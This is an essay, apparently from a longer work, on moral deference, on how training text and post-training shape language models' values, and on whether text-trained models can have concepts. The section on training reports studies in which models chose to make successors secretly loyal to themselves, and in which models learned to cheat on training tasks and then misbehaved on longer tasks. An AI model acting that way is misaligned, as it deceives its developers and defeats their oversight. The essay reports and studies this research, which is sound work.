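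### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

People readily accept an expert's word about chemistry, but accepting a moral claim in the same way can seem odd. In an example Alison Hills discussed in 2009, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

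Hills accepted that Eleanor might know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which for Hills means grasping why something is wrong well enough to explain it and to judge similar cases. If the question were about eating fish or eggs, she would have to ask her friend again. Hills argued that people need this understanding to act well for the right reasons, and therefore have reason not to settle moral questions on someone else's word.

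In 2009, Sarah McGrath thought the oddness of deferring to others about morality raised a problem for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. If moral facts exist, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and it should be sensible to defer to those people. She suggested that one difficulty is recognising who they are. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we can usually check a supposed moral expert only against our own moral opinions, which are what we wanted help with.

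Paulina Sliwa replied in 2012 that people ask for moral advice all the time and are often right to. Someone deciding how to divide an inheritance with her sister has good reason to distrust her own judgement, and a friend with nothing to gain may see more clearly what is fair. This seems right, and Hills can accept much of it, since good advice usually includes reasons. Small children also have to take much of their parents' morality on trust, but for Hills the important thing is whether they later come to understand it.

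### What language models learn from their training text

Human writing expresses a very wide range of values, so a language model that has only learned to predict text can continue a sermon or a racist pamphlet, depending on the prompt. This is much like knowing what different societies value without holding any of those values. But models may also pick up tendencies of their own, particularly when a prompt describes them as AI systems and their training text contains many stories about how such systems behave.

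Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems have. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most material about AI removed. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems faced important choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

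The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The extra documents covered situations like those in only some of the questions.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the extra documents | Bad choices, other situations |
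|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, including on situations they did not cover. The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is much weaker. A model guessing between two options would choose badly 50% of the time, so the increase from 45% to 51% could simply mean that the model became less sure which answer to give. The increase also disappeared in the other situations. Removing text about AI reduced bad choices, which is better evidence that ordinary text has some harmful influence.

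Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. They trained only one model of each kind, and the models' answers to questions about situations may not match how they would act in them.

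What a model has read about an action can apparently affect what else it learns from doing it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic of models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. Standard post-training made the models behave well in conversation, but they still misbehaved when carrying out longer tasks on their own. Training them on documents that removed the association between this sort of cheating and being bad stopped the misbehaviour from spreading.

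### What post-training adds

Post-training also affects which people's opinions a model expresses. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to American opinion surveys with the answers of different groups. They found that models trained only to predict text answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Post-training based on human ratings moved the answers of OpenAI's models closer to those of liberal, wealthier and better educated people.

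In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same surveys to vary the post-training text directly. They chose questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, such as 200 that divided Democrats from Republicans. They then trained three models on 11 sets of examples, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

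On topics covered in training, the majority's opinions usually made up a larger share of the models' answers than of the training examples. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they took the probabilities of all the answers into account, so a model always giving its most probable answer does not fully explain the exaggeration. On questions that training had not covered, the models' opinions moved in the same direction but less far. Letting the models reason before answering mostly removed the exaggeration, though they still followed the majority.

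The training method also affected how easily the researchers could undo a bias. Supervised training, in which a model learns from example answers, could restore equal agreement with both groups if the new examples were roughly balanced. Another common method, which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, left much of the old bias in place unless most of the new examples came from the opposing group. Smaller models trained on a biased model's output also acquired its preferences, even when that output included no explicit opinion questions.

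*Value Drifts* (2025) also found that supervised training largely sets the values a model expresses. Later training on widely used sets of preferred and rejected answers changed those values very little, because the two answers in each pair tended to express similar values. When the researchers made pairs whose values differed more, the same kind of training could override the values the model had learned earlier. A developer may therefore give a model values unintentionally by collecting example answers from people who tend to agree with each other.

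### What developers say they want

Some developers now publish the values they intend their models to have. Anthropic released a new version of its document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. It describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have and says that the text plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic uses it to produce artificial training data and to rank the model's answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). The document relies more on principles than on fixed rules, but it absolutely prohibits some things, such as helping with biological weapons. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts more emphasis on whose instructions a model should follow when those from OpenAI, businesses and users conflict.

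Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes Anthropic's approach as a bet that a model trained to reason about values will be safer than one that only follows guardrails. Hills's example of Eleanor shows why a developer might want a model to reason about values. A model that had learned only a list of verdicts would have no basis for judging cases the list did not cover. Askell and colleagues also consider the human record of philosophy, history and culture, which Claude learns from its training text, a better ethical resource than anything they could write, a view Burke would have recognised.

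However, a model trained on a document full of reasons will probably learn to repeat those reasons, whether or not they affect what it does. Eleanor could also memorise her friend's arguments. Seeing how she dealt with new cases would show whether she understood them. Developers have to test their models in the same way, including on long tasks where nobody has asked about values.

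## Comparing human learning with text-trained AI

James Hampton learned everything he knows about malaria from what other people said or wrote, but few would deny that he has the concept of malaria. A text-only language model has also learned about malaria from what people wrote. If learning from words didn't stop Hampton from acquiring the concept, perhaps it doesn't stop the model either. We can call this the parity argument and set it out in four steps:

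1. People learn many of their concepts chiefly from words.
2. These are real concepts.
3. A text-trained system learns in a relevantly similar way.
4. So learning from text does not by itself rule out having concepts.

Lupyan and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that human intelligence, like that of language models, depends on the mental work of countless people. They warn against taking the comparison too strictly, because models receive far more language than any person and need vast amounts of power to run.

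The conclusion is meant only to remove one reason for denying that a model has concepts. It leaves open whether any model has them. Children's beliefs about germs and blind people's knowledge of colour support the first step, as long as "words" includes speech. The second step also seems right for people. Someone who knows malaria only from books can draw inferences about it and refer to it, even if he wouldn't recognise a case. Both steps are harder to apply to a system that has only text.

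### Whether thinking requires senses

Hampton has probably had a fever and been bitten by a mosquito, so when he reads that mosquitoes spread malaria, a disease that causes fever, he already knows what some of the words stand for. Harnad argues that people learn their first words from such experience. A text-only model has no experience to start from. A critic can therefore accept that Hampton has a real concept of malaria but deny that a model could get one from the same sentences.

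In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) examines a general version of this objection, that language models do not think because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. He rejects the claim that thought requires senses. He asks readers to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses, bodily sensations or mental images. It might begin by judging that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The idea resembles Avicenna's eleventh-century description of a man who comes into existence floating in space, unable to see anything or feel his limbs, but still certain that he exists. Unlike a pure thinker, Avicenna's man has senses, though he isn't using them.

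Chalmers argues that if we can conceive of such a being, it is possible unless somebody finds a reason why not. One reason he considers is that all concepts might consist partly of sensory representations. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and even if it were true of people, we could infer little from it about other kinds of thinker. Another is that all thoughts might depend on the thinker's surroundings, as thoughts about water do on Twin Earth. This seems true of some thoughts, but not of the thought that two plus two is four. Chalmers makes the same reply to theories that connect all thought with the body or with action.

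This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a being without senses couldn't think. It is less effective against a critic of the parity argument, who only has to claim that a system can't learn concepts from text unless it already has some from experience. Chalmers says little about how a pure thinker would get the concept of two. Someone could agree that pure thinkers are possible and still doubt that training on text would produce one.

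Chalmers also accepts that a pure thinker's concepts would have limits. It could think about itself, logic, causes and truth, and even form detailed scientific hypotheses. But it could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", or actions such as dancing, and it might understand space only as mathematics. It couldn't think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to him.

Language would remove some of these limits. A being that could also understand and produce sentences might learn about Obama as newspaper readers do, by picking up his name from other people and using it to refer to the same man. It would still understand "red" only as Mary did in her black-and-white room, without having seen the color. If Chalmers is right, a text-only learner might think about malaria perfectly well while only partly understanding what a fever is.

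### An octopus on the line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone, however much text it has. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stuck on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps into the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

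The octopus does well at small talk. When A describes a catapult she has made for throwing coconuts, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears and sticks are. Bender and Koller think its earlier replies seemed meaningful only because A assumed a person had written them and worked out what that person would have meant.

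Bender and Koller's argument depends on defining meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions that people use them to communicate, which are usually about something outside language. The octopus receives the expressions but never the intentions, so listening for longer would not help it learn meaning. In another of their examples, a system learns from English text and, separately, from unlabelled photographs. Someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. They admit that this test is ridiculous given what the system learned from, but say that a person who knew English could answer.

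The bear example is less convincing now than when Bender and Koller proposed it. They gave a similar message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots in 2026 can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, partly because they have learned from a huge range of text, including accounts of bear attacks, while the octopus only overheard two people chatting. Bender and Koller also argue that a system would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say. But a system that has learned how the things people describe relate to each other wouldn't need to memorise every reply.

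The octopus would still be unable to pick out a coconut. Putnam likewise couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could recognise trees, leaves and most other things he talked about, whereas the octopus can't recognise anything. A person can have a concept of one thing without being able to recognise it, but this doesn't show that a learner could have concepts without being able to recognise anything at all.

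### Matching words to the world

The test with the photographs may be less hopeless than it looks. Suppose someone has a list of the distances between a country's towns and a map that shows the towns without their names. If the distances are irregular enough, the names can be placed on the map in only one way. Similarly, it may be possible to match words to photographs by comparing which words are alike in text with which things look alike in the photographs. Xie and Alanwar report that Anders Søgaard thinks reference can probably be learned from raw text, because the statistical patterns are stable across languages and between language and other kinds of data.

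Some experiments support this idea. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) describes research in which a program learned to translate by matching patterns of word use in two languages, without being told which words meant the same. The paper also cites a study in which language models needed only a few examples to match what they had learned from text to the things it described. Bender and Koller discuss the translation research and argue that accurate translation may not require understanding. Someone also still has to supply the photographs or examples, but if a few are enough, the text must already have provided most of the necessary structure.

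Learning meaning from text also has theoretical limits. Xie and Alanwar describe a proof by Merrill and colleagues that a learner can use the assertions in a text to reproduce what its expressions mean, provided that the language is transparent in a strong sense. The task can become impossible for any computer program if an expression's value can change with context, as it often does in ordinary language. But this is a worst-case result, so a learner could fail on some expressions and still learn a great many others. It is also separate from Cheng and Cotterell's limit on guessing what a speaker means on one occasion.

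Bender and Koller argue that a system could not learn to run Java programs just from reading them, but they concede that collections of code often contain unit tests, which specify what a program should produce from a given input. A learner that could recognise these tests might learn something about what the code means. Ordinary writing often provides similar evidence. When a novelist writes that a woman complained of the cold and her husband shut the window, readers learn what she said, what she wanted and how he understood her. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment heard very little of this kind. A model still gets these intentions only through more words, so the example weakens their argument but does not completely answer it.

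### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill think the octopus example wrongly assumes from the start that meaning depends on reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine could exist. They also understand "postage stamp" well enough to recognise kinds of stamp they have never thought about. A stamp could be made of clear glass, or be larger than a house for posting very large packages. Intelligent ants might use a scent as one. These things don't look alike, but people can see that each could be a stamp because they know a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it.

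Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a word's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, which is how its concept relates to others, as the concept of a postage stamp relates to payment, letters and delivery. They note that most people who use the equation F = ma can't explain what forces or masses ultimately are, but their thoughts about it still mean something.

On this view, a model grasps meanings if its internal states relate to each other in the right way, and knowing that it learned from text doesn't tell us whether they do. Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach a model these relations because people's concepts helped to produce the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity causes those movements. They also cite a 1980 paper by Norman Packard and colleagues, who showed that measurements of one changing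 quantity can sometimes reveal the structure of a system with several such quantities.

One problem is that a concept's role may not determine what the concept is about, since "water" has the same role on Twin Earth but refers to a different liquid. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for only some words. If the externalists are right, a model might borrow the reference of names and words for substances from the people who wrote its training text.

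Another problem is that people's conceptual roles include connections to things outside language. Someone who has the concept of a stamp can lick one and stick it on an envelope. Piantadosi and Hill agree that a model without such connections has a poorer concept, but argue that it still has one. They point out that "water" was meaningful before chemists discovered that it is H₂O. Their view seems right for stamps, which people define mainly by what they are for. It is less convincing for "sour", because a learner who knows only how sourness relates to lemons, vinegar and pulling a face doesn't know the taste, which is the main thing the word is about.

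### Experience at second hand

A defender of the parity argument can also argue that a text-only model does draw on experience, though indirectly, through other people. The people who wrote its training text had tasted lemons and been afraid of dogs, and this affected what they wrote. Lupyan and colleagues think that a model trained to predict such text learns about the world as people have experienced it and divided it up. Chalmers similarly says that extensive text about what people perceive gives models a kind of indirect sensory grounding.

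Yang and colleagues' tests suggest that text contains much of this information, though Xu and colleagues found models weaker on the senses and movement. In *The role of language in human and machine intelligence* (Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, 2025), Anna Ivanova reports that language models consistently had gaps in physical and spatial knowledge but had learned a surprising amount about social concepts. This may be because writers explain quarrels and friendships in detail but seldom say exactly where everything in a room is. Newer models may have smaller gaps, so her results don't establish what models can never learn from text.

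Having information about an experience is different from having the experience. Xie and Alanwar compare language to a codebook that speakers share. Each word is like an entry number, and each speaker's mind holds the contents of the entry. They think text gives a model the numbers and the relations between entries, but that the model can only infer the contents from neighbouring entries. They compare the model to a person born blind who learns from language how animals look.

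Comparing a text-only model to a blind person is fair for colour but misleading for concepts in general. A blind person has to infer what "scarlet" is like to a sighted person, but she knows warmth, roughness, hunger and the sound of a trumpet from experience. She also knows what it is like to perceive something, which may help her understand what other people mean by seeing. A text-only model would have to infer the content of every concept from text. Studies of blind people therefore show that someone can learn a great deal about one sense through words when she has the others, but they don't show what a learner with no senses could do.

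### How children and models learn

Models train on vastly more language than people encounter, which suggests that the two learn differently. But this doesn't show that they end up with different concepts. A pupil who needs a hundred examples to understand negative numbers may understand them just as well as one who needs three. People may need less language because they can connect it with what they already know from experience.

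Children don't learn their first words by listening passively. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. In another study, babies learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers aged 18 to 20 months learned the name of an object when an adult was paying attention to it with them, but not when the speaker was behind a screen. Text-trained AI learns very differently, by predicting the next word of a text.

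However, Hampton learned about malaria after early childhood. Adults can learn from a book by someone they have never met, so the parity argument is more plausible for concepts people learn later in life. But adults can learn from books only because they first learned to talk from the people around them. The critic can therefore repeat the earlier objection that people learn from text with the help of abilities they did not get from text.

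In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2021), Lake and Murphy add that people use words because they want things. In one example, Marjorie tells Todd that she can't go to a reception because of Fred, who turns out to be her dog. Todd understands because he knows that dogs need food, walks and company. In their view, the word "dog" points to this knowledge, which is connected with what people see and do. They thought the language models of the time depended too much on patterns in text and too little on the goals, desires and beliefs that people use words to express.

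A current language model could easily explain why Marjorie has to go home, so making that inference may not require having a dog or even a home. But Marjorie mentions her dog, Fred, because she cares about him. A text-only model can predict what someone who cared about a dog would say, but that doesn't mean it has the same reason to say it. This difference matters most for words such as "promise", "need" and "love", because part of understanding them is knowing why they matter to people. It seems to matter much less for "malaria" as used in a biology textbook.

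### Imitation and inquiry

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, describe language models as very good at imitation, which passes on what people already know. Children imitate too, but they also try to find out what is true by acting on the world and changing their minds when they turn out to be wrong. Yiu and colleagues argue that culture needs both imitation and discovery, since without discovery there would be nothing to imitate.

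The researchers tested this with questions about everyday objects. In one, a person has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and participants could choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent to help. The plant pot would work. People associate the lid with the sleeve, but it wouldn't help, and the succulent is irrelevant. The researchers also asked which object went best with the sleeve.

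| Expected answers | Children aged 3–7 (42) | Adults (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Which object goes with the usual tool? | 88.4% | 84.9% |
| Which object could do its job? | 85.2% | 95.7% |

Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, did almost as well as people at choosing which objects go together. They were much worse at finding a substitute and tended to choose things like the coffee lid.

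In other experiments, children played with a virtual machine that lit up when they put certain blocks, called "blickets", on it. The machine sometimes needed one blicket and sometimes two together. Even four-year-olds worked out which blocks were blickets by trying them. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models, which had trouble working out how the machine functioned.

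These models are now several generations old, so their mistakes are poor evidence of what systems can do in 2026. The comparison was also uneven, because the children chose what to try next while the models only read about what the children had done. A scientist, too, might learn less from reading someone else's notes than from running the experiment herself. But this difference partly supports Yiu and colleagues' main point, that learners benefit from being able to try things in the world and see what happens.

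Even if models could only imitate, the parity argument would still hold for many concepts. Hampton has not done any experiments on malaria. He accepted what other people had found out, and Yiu and colleagues would presumably not deny that he has the concept. They could better reply that people don't just store what they hear, but try to fit it with what they have seen, as the children who described a hollow Earth did. Someone who learns this way can notice that a claim conflicts with her other beliefs and try to find out which is wrong. A text-only model can also detect a conflict between two sentences, but during its main training it cannot check them by observing the world.

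### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, develop this into a general view of language models. They group models with writing, print, libraries and internet search, which let people use information that others have gathered. They therefore think it is a mistake to ask how intelligent a model is, as if it were a person or an animal. They also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which summarise information as well as passing it on. A price, for example, combines facts about supply and demand that no buyer or seller knows in full.

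On this view, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters the model has summarised, and with the workers who rated its answers. Cosma Shalizi, one of Farrell's co-authors, describes models in a 2025 post as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". Farrell and Shalizi restate the view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) and say that thinking of large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error.

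Treating language models as a way of passing on what people have already said is useful for thinking about AI's effects on society, and it explains why models contain so much information about things they have never encountered. But it doesn't show that models lack concepts. A village storyteller also passes on what earlier people said and changes it for a new audience, and she has concepts. We could describe her role in the culture completely without mentioning what goes on in her head, so describing what a model does for its users doesn't settle what it has learned.

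Farrell and colleagues therefore need to show that models lack something minds have. They say that people and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their ideas about it and set themselves new goals, while language models have no conception of truth and falsity and just generate text. They accept that an artificial system could do these things in principle, but wrote in March 2025 that all existing attempts were very far from human abilities. That claim needs testing again as systems change. It is also possible to have some concepts without being able to set new goals, as a person with severe apathy after a brain injury might.

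### Learning from images, feedback and action

The leading AI systems of 2026 no longer learn only from text, which weakens several of these objections. Bender and Koller said that their argument did not apply to systems that also learn from other kinds of data, such as photographs or examples labelled with their meanings. Cheng and Cotterell note that when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, it gets information about whether it communicated successfully. The octopus never received this information, because A couldn't tell it when it had misunderstood.

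Systems that receive images can also do some of what Lake and Murphy asked for, such as describing a scene. Systems that control a computer can carry out instructions and check whether they succeeded. When such a system runs a program it wrote, it can learn from an error message that its idea was wrong. This is a simple form of the inquiry that Yiu and colleagues found missing, though usually in a much narrower world than a child's.

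However, giving a system images doesn't ensure that it connects them properly with words. Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave six models images and text that disagreed with each other. An ideal observer would rely more on the text as the image became less reliable. The models did too, but their reliance shifted only 11% to 82% as much. Many of their answers copied the text.

Xie and Alanwar also tested systems that control robots. One carried out its instructions 97% of the time in a scene where only the instructions indicated what to do. In other scenes, the layout of the objects had always matched the task during training, so the system could do the task without using the instructions. When the researchers swapped the instructions in those scenes, it never did the new task. Another system followed the swapped instructions 28% of the time and completed neither task 42% of the time. These results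 show that a system can have both words and perceptions and still learn to use only one of them, though they don't show how every robot or leading model would behave.

Chalmers notes that computers represent both text and images as strings of numbers, so someone could convert an image file into text and give it to a text-only model. He suspects that a powerful enough model could process the image about as well in either form. It would then be strange if a model designed for images had a sensory concept of red and a text-only model did not. Perhaps both can have such concepts, or neither can, or only the model designed for images can, because images play a different part in how it works. Chalmers tentatively favors the view that both can, since processing a converted image might count as a sort of sensing.

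If he is right, the distinction between text-only systems and others matters less than it seems. But the text people inherit does not include image files converted into text. Nobody learns about lemons by reading millions of numbers that record the colour of each point in a photograph. Studying a model that learned to see this way would not show how far ordinary writing can replace experience.

Images and feedback also do little to answer the objection about caring. A system trained to complete tasks may act as if it wants to complete them. Whether this counts as wanting depends on what wanting is. If it only means choosing actions that bring about a result, some current systems probably qualify. If it requires feelings such as hunger or affection, better cameras will not help. The objection that models don't know how anything feels also remains for anyone who thinks a system can process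 images without having experiences.

These developments complicate the parity argument. A system that learns from images, people's reactions and its own mistakes resembles a person more closely, so it is easier to believe that it has concepts. But it resembles Hampton reading about malaria partly because it has sources other than text. Its success would be good evidence that artificial systems can acquire concepts, but not that they can do so from text alone.

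### From having concepts to having a mind

The modest conclusion that learning from text doesn't by itself prevent a model from having a concept therefore seems reasonable for many concepts, especially ones such as "postage stamp" that depend mainly on their relations to other concepts. It is least convincing for "sour" and similar words. Even where the conclusion holds, a particular model might lack a concept such as malaria because it gives inconsistent answers or can't apply what it has learned to a new case.

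To show that a model understands a concept as people do, someone would have to show that it can do much the same things with the concept, and for similar reasons. Tests designed for people may be a poor way to show this. In the 2025 symposium, Sean Trott describes research in which a language model was somewhat sensitive to whether characters in a story had false beliefs, though less so than most people. He notes that researchers disagree about whether the same test measures the same ability in people and models. A child who passes the false-belief test about Sally's marble also knows what it is like to look for something in the wrong place, and the test assumes this sort of background.

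Showing that a model is conscious would take a different premise. Chalmers says that he has answered only the argument from missing senses, and that arguments about consciousness need separate treatment. In one of the best-known of these, from 1980, John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for answering questions in it. People outside think someone in the room understands Chinese. The Blog of the APA's *I, Large Language Model* (2025) concludes from this example that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, and therefore isn't enough for consciousness. Many philosophers reply that the person is only one part of the system and that the whole system might understand.

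Searle's argument doesn't depend on where the rules came from, so it would apply equally to a system that learned from cameras. He could accept that learning from text is no special obstacle and still deny that a computer understands anything. Someone who disagrees with him would still need positive evidence to conclude that a model is conscious, and the model's descriptions of its feelings provide little.

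Concluding that a system has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake, requires yet another premise. Many philosophers think moral status depends on being able to suffer or to have things go well or badly for oneself. A system could have an excellent concept of malaria without being able to suffer, and it would be wrong to let a newborn baby catch malaria even though she has no concept of it.
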